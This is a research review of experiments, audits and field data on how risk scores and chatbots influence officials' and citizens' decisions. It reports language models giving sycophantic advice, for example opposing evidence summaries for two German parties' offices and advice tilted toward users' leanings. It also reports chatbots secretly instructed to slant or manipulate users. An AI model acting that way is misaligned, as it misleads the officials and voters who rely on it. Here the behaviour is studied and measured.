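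This result concerns the source of the advice, which corresponds to the 2 points in the caseworker example. The studies had no group that chose without a score, so nobody can calculate over-reliance in the broader sense. It was at most about 12 points, because no more than 12 per cent of any group followed the score. Following the score may not have been a mistake, since anyone who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had good reason to trust it. Yet about nine in ten participants overrode it. They treated the consultants' score in much the same way, so they may simply have trusted a written evaluation more than a number.

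The third study took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag families for fraud checks. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and no longer significant, at 6.9 per cent for the algorithm and 8.8 per cent for the consultants. The civil servants' aversion to the algorithm was therefore probably a reaction to the news.

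### Selective adherence among citizens but not officials

In the second and third studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch surname and half saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 per cent when it counted against the Dutch one. The pattern was reversed among civil servants, with 5.0 per cent following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3 per cent against the Dutch one.

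The evidence of selective adherence among citizens is weak. It passes the usual 5 per cent significance level only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had stated that prediction in advance, but the p-value in a two-sided test is 0.08. The algorithm did not make the bias worse. The gap between the two teachers was 1 point when the score came from the algorithm and almost 7 points when it came from consultants, though this difference could be due to chance. Because every participant saw a score, we cannot tell whether citizens trusted it more when it fitted a stereotype or were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score.

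The civil servants may have behaved differently because professional training had taught them to resist prejudice, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this, since other research has found discrimination among well-trained officials. The civil servants may also have given the answer they thought looked best, because a panel linked to the government had invited them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour a third explanation, that the scandal had made officials more alert to ethnic discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants, the invitation and the date all changed between the second study and the third, so the data cannot show whether it is correct.

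An American experiment did include people who saw no score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, gave 554 online participants descriptions of real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each one, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be arrested again. Some also saw a risk score. For each defendant, the score's influence is

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score)

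The influence of a risk score is how far it moves people's estimates, as a share of the gap between the score and the estimates people make without it. If people guess 30 per cent on their own, the score is 50 per cent and people who see it say 40 per cent, the influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's own guesses, it raised their estimates about 26 per cent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36 per cent more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was black.

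These participants' estimates were less accurate than the score on their screen, so they would have done better to copy it. They also judged their own ability poorly, and the more confident ones tended to do worse. A rule letting people override the score whenever they felt sure would therefore not have helped this group.

### When a score changes how much risk people accept

A better estimate of risk does not automatically lead to a better decision. A judge also has to consider a defendant's liberty, and an official who gives out public loans is supposed to help people whom banks turn away. A score is meant to affect such decisions by changing how risky a person seems, but it can also change policy by shifting how much risk officials will accept.

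Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found a way to separate these effects. They needed to know how risky each case seemed to the people deciding it, but asking would have made those people think harder about risk. So they split 2,140 online participants into two groups, one that only estimated risks and one that only made decisions about the same cases. Within each group, some saw a score and some did not. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for a case as a proxy for what the deciders believed about it.

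In the loans task, participants approved or rejected applications for government home-improvement loans. The results fit two equations, in which *R* is the perceived risk of default in tens of percentage points:

log-odds of rejection without a score = −4.15 + 0.60 × *R*

log-odds of rejection with a score = −3.41 + 0.65 × *R*

For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, *R* is 3. The first equation gives log-odds of −2.35, which is an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection. The second gives −1.46, or 18.8 per cent. At the same perceived risk, someone who has seen a score is more than twice as likely to reject the applicant.

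This change in caution cancelled out the benefit the score should have brought. People without the score overestimated the risks, and seeing it lowered their average estimate from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. In Green and Chen's simulations, that correction alone would have reduced rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent, but with the change in caution included, rejections came to 23.2 per cent.

In the bail task, showing people the risk score made their decisions depend more on risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 per cent and rose by 8.7 points at 60 per cent. Detention fell overall, but by more for white defendants than for black defendants. The simulations suggest that the greater weight on risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

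Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk. Advisers who report only a probability intend to let the decision-maker set the threshold for action, but in these tasks seeing the probability seems to have shifted that threshold. If judges responded the same way, a court that bought such software would change the balance between liberty and safety without a vote by any legislature.

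Different incentives may partly explain the loans result. The estimators could earn a bonus for accuracy and the deciders could not, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the score. If they still thought the loans were risky, they would have kept rejecting them at the old rate without becoming more cautious. Inattention can't fully explain the result, because across applicants the rejections did move with the estimates, though by less than half as much. Green and Chen do not know why the score affected loans and bail differently.

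Risk scores might affect judges' decisions too. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment recorded only the sentences, so the score may have changed the judges' estimates of risk, the weight they gave to risk, or both.

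### West Point cadets and the public

Military officers should be a good test of whether people can learn to use advice well, since their training covers decisions under pressure and, increasingly, AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their own.

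This design suits the over-reliance measure because each person's first answer shows what they would have said without advice. Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of rounds with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. But the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so participants could make this mistake only in the other half. The better estimate of over-reliance counts only rounds with wrong advice, where the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

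Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was equally common in both. That figure is hard to trust because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, and the paper's total is 1,592. If rounds with agreement are included, someone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting good advice. This would inflate measured aversion in both groups, and probably more among cadets, who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

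The difference in over-reliance looks real, but training may not be the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when young people had much more experience of AI. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, and people who know the answer need advice less. The adjusted figures do account for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference.

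As in the first two Dutch studies, neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advice. Cadets did respond to information about quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when the testing was unfinished. Giving more weight to a tested adviser, whether human or AI, is sensible if the description is honest.

### How far ordinary evidence moves elected officials

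Knowing how politicians treat other advice helps in judging whether they give a model too much weight. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, council members and school board members. Daniel Bergan and colleagues showed each official strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote.

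Strong evidence raised officials' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Conservative officials found even strong evidence for cash assistance less persuasive than other officials did, but on rent control the ideological divide disappeared when the evidence was strong.

The difference between responses to strong and weak evidence is a more useful measure than the one-point shift. A council that moves one point after a forecast from a well-tested model is treating it like any other good evidence. If it moves as much after one from an untested model, it is relying on the model too much. Bergan and colleagues did not compare human evidence with model output, and that experiment still needs to be done. They measured officials' opinions right after they read the evidence, rather than their votes. The officials had volunteered from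 a contact database of more than 15,000, so they may have been unusually interested in research.

### Explanations, deciding first and accountability

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a risk score. Online, 1,156 participants estimated risks for defendants and 732 estimated risks for borrowers. One group saw no score, and another saw only the number. A third group saw the score already filled in as their answer, which they could change. A fourth saw the score and which features had raised or lowered it, and a fifth learned the true outcome after each estimate. A sixth group made an estimate first, then saw the score and could revise.

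The experimenters graded each estimate with a version of the Brier score:

accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person missed court, was arrested again or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 20 per cent earns 0.96 if the outcome is 0 and 0.36 if it is 1.

Participants assessed both defendants and borrowers most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the score. Every other version except the one with feedback also reliably improved accuracy compared with having no score. But racial bias persisted in every version, and participants never relied on the score more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

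The failure of feedback is surprising, but single outcomes may be a poor guide to whether a score is accurate. If a defendant with a 20 per cent risk misses court, the score may still have been right, because one in five such defendants will. A participant would therefore be wrong to lose faith in the score because of that case alone.

An explanation that lists the features behind a score can show that the score is high because of earlier missed court dates, but not that a clerk entered those dates in the wrong file. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which varying the explanation did not change people's accuracy. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation may still help a defendant challenge a score, but these experiments did not test that.

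Asking officials to decide before they see the score requires little beyond some extra time on each case. It also records what each official thought beforehand, so an agency could measure how much its staff rely on the score without running a separate experiment. We don't know whether deciding first prevents the shift in caution seen in the loans task, because this experiment asked for estimates, not decisions.

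Older research on automation gives some support for holding decision-makers accountable. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000, people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. But if officials expect to be blamed mainly for mistakes they make when overriding the software's advice, accountability gives them a reason to follow that advice.

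Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Agencies could therefore make it as easy to reject a score as to accept it. Green and Chen mention systems that do the reverse, treating the score as the default and requiring judges to justify any departure. An agency that wants written reasons could ask for them whether the judge follows the score or departs from it.

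Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on an AI system. For example, a benefits office could add a few invented files with wrong scores to the queue and check which staff catch the errors.

### From an online task to a ministry or court

Green and Chen argue that lay experiments deserve to be taken seriously because judges show many of the same biases as other people, and because some patterns from earlier online tasks resemble what researchers have since observed in courts. Experiments can also reveal a problem before an agency uses the software. But similar behaviour does not imply similar rates, so the figure of 8.3 points for loan rejections does not show how many more applicants a real loans office would turn down.

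Officials may respond to scores differently from participants in experiments, partly because they use them for longer. Participants in the bail and loans experiment spent about 19 minutes on it, while a caseworker may use the same score for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience with a system that performs well could make officials more deferential, in which case a short experiment would understate how much they defer. Experience of bad scores could have the opposite effect. Only workplace records can show how often officials override a score once they are used to it.

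Most participants also work alone, whereas many officials discuss cases with colleagues. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of child-welfare team discussions and found that staff disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An average over all cases could hide that pattern. The experimental tasks resemble ministers' work even less, because ministers usually see only a summary of a forecast. They may also ask a chatbot, which, unlike a numerical forecast, can give arguments for its answer.

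Online experiments provide their weakest evidence on whether advice displaces officials' judgment, because participants lose nothing by rejecting a score. If a chancellor rejects a forecast, the government may have to pay higher interest on its debt. A judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score may be criticised in the press. Officials under such pressure may follow advice even when they know it is wrong.

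## Tests of the policy advice that language models give

A risk score gives a judge a single number, but when a minister asks a chatbot how to reduce traffic in the capital, the answer also frames the problem, perhaps as congestion rather than air quality. It covers only three or four of the dozens of possible options and often includes an argument for one of them. The minister can disagree with the argument, but she may never notice that an option was left out.

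Policy advice from a language model is harder to test than a risk score, because many policy questions have no agreed right answer. Some researchers therefore audit the models by changing a detail in the question that should not affect the answer, or by comparing the answers with real budgets and laws. Others have people talk to a chatbot and measure how their opinions or decisions change.

### The same question from two German parties

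AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how algorithms affect society, gave language models the kind of prompts that officials might write. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes a prompt in which a policy analyst asks for replies to two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and one from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices want to be "evidence-based" and ask which position the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence.

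Neither office could have detected the problem from its own reply. At the hearing, each side could have cited its reply from the same model as "the evidence" against the other.

The emails differed in more than the politician's party, so the test does not show that the model was responding to party. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong rules and feared the power of dominant firms, while Merz's office worried about the cost of compliance. The analyst had also asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The reversal may therefore be ordinary sycophancy towards a stated opinion. Finding out would require sending each email under both names. If the model responds to the stated worries, deleting politicians' names from prompts would not help.

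Marsh stresses that these tests were small and that in some similar cases the change made no such difference, or the model pointed out that the prompt asked it to support a particular view. The tests show that such a reversal can happen, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

### One argument under different letterheads

In another AlgorithmWatch test, a model rated the strength of an argument for reconsidering nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the argument was attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, which is part of a university, and 0.58 when the same words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's written assessment called the pro-nuclear stance "highly implausible" for the foundation. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has convinced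 even opponents of nuclear power.

These ratings come from an audit described in Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). He ran 26 tests on two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, usually presenting one text under seven attributions in a single conversation. The ratings never changed in eight tests, and in the rest the reasons for the changes were inconsistent. An argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing was rated lower under Esken's name because it did not fit her party's usual position, but an argument for reforming the limit was rated higher under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because it did not fit his. Earlier ratings also remained in the conversation, so the order of the names may explain some of the changes.

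Loi removed that problem in a larger study, registering the design in advance and requesting each rating separately. He collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluation system. In the result he puts first, GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about American AI policy, each attributed in some requests to the anti-war group CODEPINK and in others to the College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
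|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

If the model simply trusted one group more, the gap would be about the same for both arguments. Instead the two gaps differ by

−0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301

so the effect of the name depends on the argument that goes with it. Not every system behaved this way. For GPT-4o and the evaluation system, this difference never exceeded 0.05, the study's reference point for a sizeable effect.

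Loi thinks models should give some weight to the source of a claim when an official cannot check it. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may lose allies, which is a reason to take it seriously. He objects that the models merged three questions into one score: whether the source really made the argument, whether the source is credible, and whether the argument is any good. An official who only wants to know whether the argument is good can remove the source's name before pasting in the text.

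### Budgets, bills and ballots

Other audits compare a model's advice with what governments do. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Each model produced six budgets for each country, 48 in all. On average, the models gave about 15 per cent to pensions, which take 40 to 45 per cent of social spending in Europe, and nearly 9 per cent to housing, which takes about 2 per cent. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people talk about more than what governments pay for.

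The comparison exaggerates the gap. The twelve areas include education, justice and the environment, but nearly all of the real spending in the comparison goes to pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing. A fairer comparison uses only the five areas for which the paper gives both figures: pensions, health, family, employment and housing. Pensions then receive about a quarter of the money in the models' allocations and about half of real spending. Health receives just under a third of both, so the models no longer appear to underfund it, but they still give housing a larger share than it receives in reality.

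Actual spending is not a standard of good policy either. Spain spends so much on pensions partly because it has promised them to people who paid contributions for decades. A model that divides the money from scratch may not account for those promises. That omission would make its budget poor advice for next year, but it would not show that the priorities are wrong.

The differences between models are more worrying for a ministry. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6 per cent of the budget to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9 per cent. A ministry that switched from one model to the other would get very different advice on pensions, even though nobody had chosen a new pensions policy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although the prompts described different national problems. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across six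 identical requests, so an official who asked only once could have got an unusual answer.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested whether models could help legislators with real bills. Lucau and Voicu gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the published memoranda. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged more than 4.6, and three from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

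The models did well on standard bills, such as those that put an EU directive into national law. For politically unusual bills, they gave plausible reasons with no basis in the official record. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to find the right kinds of argument but support them with wrong details, such as invented article numbers. Members of parliament probably need the least help with standard bills, so the average scores overstate how useful the models would be to them. The scores also measure only how well a model reproduces the case for a bill, whereas a good adviser would point out its flaws.

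Voters who ask chatbots for advice face a similar risk. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 lower house election. Changing a profile's policy views shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with at most 7 points for changing its demographic details. Voters should want advice that depends more on their views than on their demographics, but all five models steered left-leaning profiles towards the Communist Party, although Japan has other parties on the left.

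Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* attributes the problem in Japan partly to what the models can read. Many news organisations that check political claims now block AI companies from collecting their articles, while some campaign websites remain open. If that is right, a party could gain recommendations by publishing more text, and a neutral instruction to the model would not correct the imbalance. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots also tend to favour certain parties when Danish voters ask whom to support.

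Audits go out of date quickly. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 American election campaign. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. A ministry that approved a chatbot in January would therefore need to repeat its tests later in the year.

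### What a biased chatbot does to a mayor's budget

An audit can show that a model leans one way, but not whether the lean affects anyone's decision. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to imagine being a city mayor with leftover money to divide between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot running GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, and then made a final decision. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to be liberal or conservative for some participants and gave it no such slant for the rest.

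People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when those politics differed from their own. The table gives the average change in each share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

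Some of these changes might also have happened after a talk with the neutral chatbot. Only the two largest changes in each row were statistically different, at the 5 per cent level, from the changes among people who used that chatbot.

Slightly more than half of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they seem to have been swayed about as much as those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing helps a little. It may not help much because the chatbots differed mainly in what they talked about. In the conversations, the biased and neutral chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values, but the conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. A mayor who knows that her chatbot is conservative still has to think of the considerations it left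 out.

This experiment shows what a deliberately slanted chatbot could do, but it doesn't establish how ordinary ones behave. Deliberate slant is still a realistic worry for a government, because Fisher and colleagues produced it with hidden instructions alone, and a supplier could do the same. In a separate task on little-known policies, even the neutral chatbot moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually favour.

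### Persuasion trials with newer models

Larger trials have since tested newer models with open orders to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two with 19,145 American participants in total. The effect of a chatbot is

effect = share who hold its position after the chat − share who hold it in a comparison group with no political message

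In the first trial, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. When they argued against a $15 minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study. In the second trial, chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

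These effects are large, but the nearly one person in five who changed may include people who only went from mild support to indifference, because Chen and colleagues counted neutral people together with those opposed to a policy. They also measured opinions straight after the conversation. The comparison with campaign videos is uneven, because a video lasted at most a minute while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and replied to objections. The conversation is still the relevant case for a minister who discusses a policy with a chatbot.

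It is less clear what makes the chatbots persuasive. Earlier research had found that instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive. In the second trial, the same instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a national issue, while a comparison group read cards slanted the same way. The chatbot changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on whether they gave up part of their bonus for the cause.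 Some changes of opinion in such trials may therefore not last when acting on them requires a sacrifice.

The team also compared a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with one told only to persuade people without deceiving them. The first used such tactics in 30.3 per cent of its messages and the second in 8.8 per cent, but their success on public policy did not differ significantly. A rule against manipulative language would therefore not be enough to keep a chatbot from influencing policy. The results from India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a government should be careful about relying on tests done in other countries.

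### Flattery that narrows disagreement

When people consult a chatbot without telling it to change their minds, as most do, the more common worry is that it will agree with them and make them more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) with 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of task, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

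The chatbot did flatter people. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was already leaning. But the decisions of people with opposite leanings moved closer together. Those leaning towards a higher number (a larger gift, for example) went down by 0.113 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot, and those leaning towards a lower number went up by 0.103. The change in the gap between them was

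−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

or about 0.22 standard deviations. Without the chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversation closed about a fifth of it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the gap to grow.

The likely explanation is that an answer that mostly agrees with someone can still contain something new, in this case among the 38 per cent of considerations that did not support the participant. Participants also became somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that they were learning and not just giving in.

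But when Conlon and Schwardmann increased the chatbot's sycophancy by telling it to make people feel confident about their leaning, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77 per cent and the narrowing almost vanished. They also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. All of them were sycophantic, but less so than the chatbot with that instruction, and sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024.

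Politics was a small part of this experiment. One task asked people to rate a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation, and a few others involved redistribution or public goods, but none mentioned a party. Someone choosing how much of $3 to give away has less to defend than a minister who has promised voters a policy. Decisions that become more alike are also not necessarily better when the question has no correct answer.

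Chatbots can also help or harm decisions that have nothing to do with politics. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT, which applies behavioural science to public policy, tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States for familiar errors of judgement. In one scenario, a club has paid for a hotel room when a better one becomes available for free. People were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel if the non-refundable payment was large rather than small. The gap fell to 16 points among people who had to consult a chatbot. In another scenario, about magazine subscriptions, the chatbot made people more susceptible to a marketing trick. About 30 per cent of those who had to use a chatbot dropped out, compared with 6 per cent of those who did not, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

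### Egorov and Sonin's model of political advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a formal model to work out when an accommodating adviser does damage. The AI in the model has better information than the user about some fact that matters to the user. It is designed both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

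A simplified example shows why this harms even users who know about it. Suppose a minister wants to introduce rent control and asks how much it will reduce the supply of flats. An accurate adviser would answer "not at all", "slightly" or "severely", depending on the evidence. An accommodating adviser would say "slightly" even when the true answer is "severely". A minister who takes "slightly" at face value will therefore be too optimistic. A minister who knows that the adviser does this won't be fooled, but she can't tell whether the true answer is "slightly" or "severely".

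In the full model, people who underestimate the AI's incentive let their politics distort their beliefs about facts, which leads to polarisation. Better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion matters most when people's preferences conflict with their existing beliefs. A minister who favours rent control but suspects that it will reduce supply is therefore more at risk than one who has always thought it harmless, because the AI can talk her out of her doubt.

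Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic about experienced users. In their own simple model, people who expect a certain amount of flattery can fully correct for it, and only an unexpected amount misleads them. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings, which fits that idea. But the weaker effect of the extra-sycophantic chatbot fits both models, because people may not have expected so much flattery, or its answers may have contained less information.

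Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to test real systems. A researcher can vary what users say they want separately from what they say they believe, and then work out from the answers how far the advice still follows the facts. AlgorithmWatch's two emails differed in the politician, the party and the stated concern. A ministry could find out which of these its chatbot responds to by sending it a set of emails that vary one thing at a time.

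### Tailored answers, shared answers and missing officials

Some of this evidence suggests that chatbots give each user a different answer, and some suggests that they pull everyone towards the same one, but both can be true. The replies to Esken and Merz differed, but if each contained a few good points for the other side, the two offices could still have ended up closer together. Hvylya reports a similar pattern in a Financial Times analysis, in which chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes even when the chatbots had information about the users' politics.

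The evidence for convergence is stronger than AlgorithmWatch's evidence of tailoring, because it comes from a large randomised experiment on decisions rather than a few examples of text. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were making up their minds, whereas the analyst in AlgorithmWatch's prompt was helping politicians prepare testimony. A politician who wants evidence for a position they have already chosen may never read the opposing points, or may delete them from the draft.

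If officials in five departments put similar questions to the same chatbot and get similar answers, their minister may think that five departments have independently reached the same view. Marsh warns about this kind of false consensus, which nobody can detect by checking one answer at a time. The budget audit suggests that putting the question to several models would be a partial check. It would have exposed the models' disagreement over Spanish pensions, but not the generous share they all gave housing.

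The experiments on people in this section recruited members of the public, mostly from online panels, and none set out to recruit officials. The audits involved no users. The Romanian study used real bills, but no legislator read the models' answers. AlgorithmWatch had to invent its prompts because governments have released so few real ones.

Officials may be harder to influence than the participants in these experiments, since they often know the subject and have colleagues who will object. But time pressure may make them easier to influence, because a civil servant with twenty minutes before a meeting might paste a chatbot's first answer into a briefing. The minister would then read the chatbot's framing and choice of options under the civil servant's name and, unlike the participants, wouldn't know what the chatbot had been asked.

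A trial with officials is feasible, since Bergan and colleagues have already tested how elected local officials respond to evidence. A similar trial could present the same evidence to half the officials in a written summary and to the other half through a chatbot that has been given their party affiliation.

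## Field data from risk scores in public agencies

Courts and welfare agencies used risk scores long before chatbots, so researchers can study years of decisions that sent people to jail or opened investigations into their families. Officials made these decisions under pressures that online experiments leave out, such as a backlog of cases or a reporter asking why a judge released someone. The records are harder to interpret than experiments because most agencies introduce a score for everyone at once, often along with other reforms, and few record what their staff would have decided without it.

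### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new policy required judges to consider the score and recommended that they not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores.

The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Kentucky as a case study of how much the effects of such tools depend on the way judges use them.

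The main weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that several things changed at once in 2011. The economist Alex Albright isolated the effect of one change, the introduction of a recommendation based on the defendant's risk level. Judges could already see that level before June 2011, and it was calculated the same way afterward, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. If judges cared only about information, the recommendation should not have affected their decisions.

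Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which now came with a lenient recommendation, to high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent in the first group relative to the second. Some of that rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, and put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cutoff. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom a judge would hardly need a score to identify as low-risk.

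Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces if a released defendant commits a crime, because some of it falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but contain no measure of blame. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as what the state wanted them to do. The method also assumes that nothing else in 2011 affected low- and moderate-risk cases differently from high-risk ones.

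These findings are compatible with Stevenson's. Albright's data cover only 2011 to 2013, so they do not show whether the effect lasted. The fading that Stevenson found suggests that much of it may not have lasted.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could divert low-risk people from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for a diversion recommendation. Those on the lenient side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

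Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Judges locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but more of them were high-risk and fewer were low-risk. If the score had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. This comparison is less reliable than the one at the cutoff, because outcomes for the two groups might have diverged over those years even without the score.

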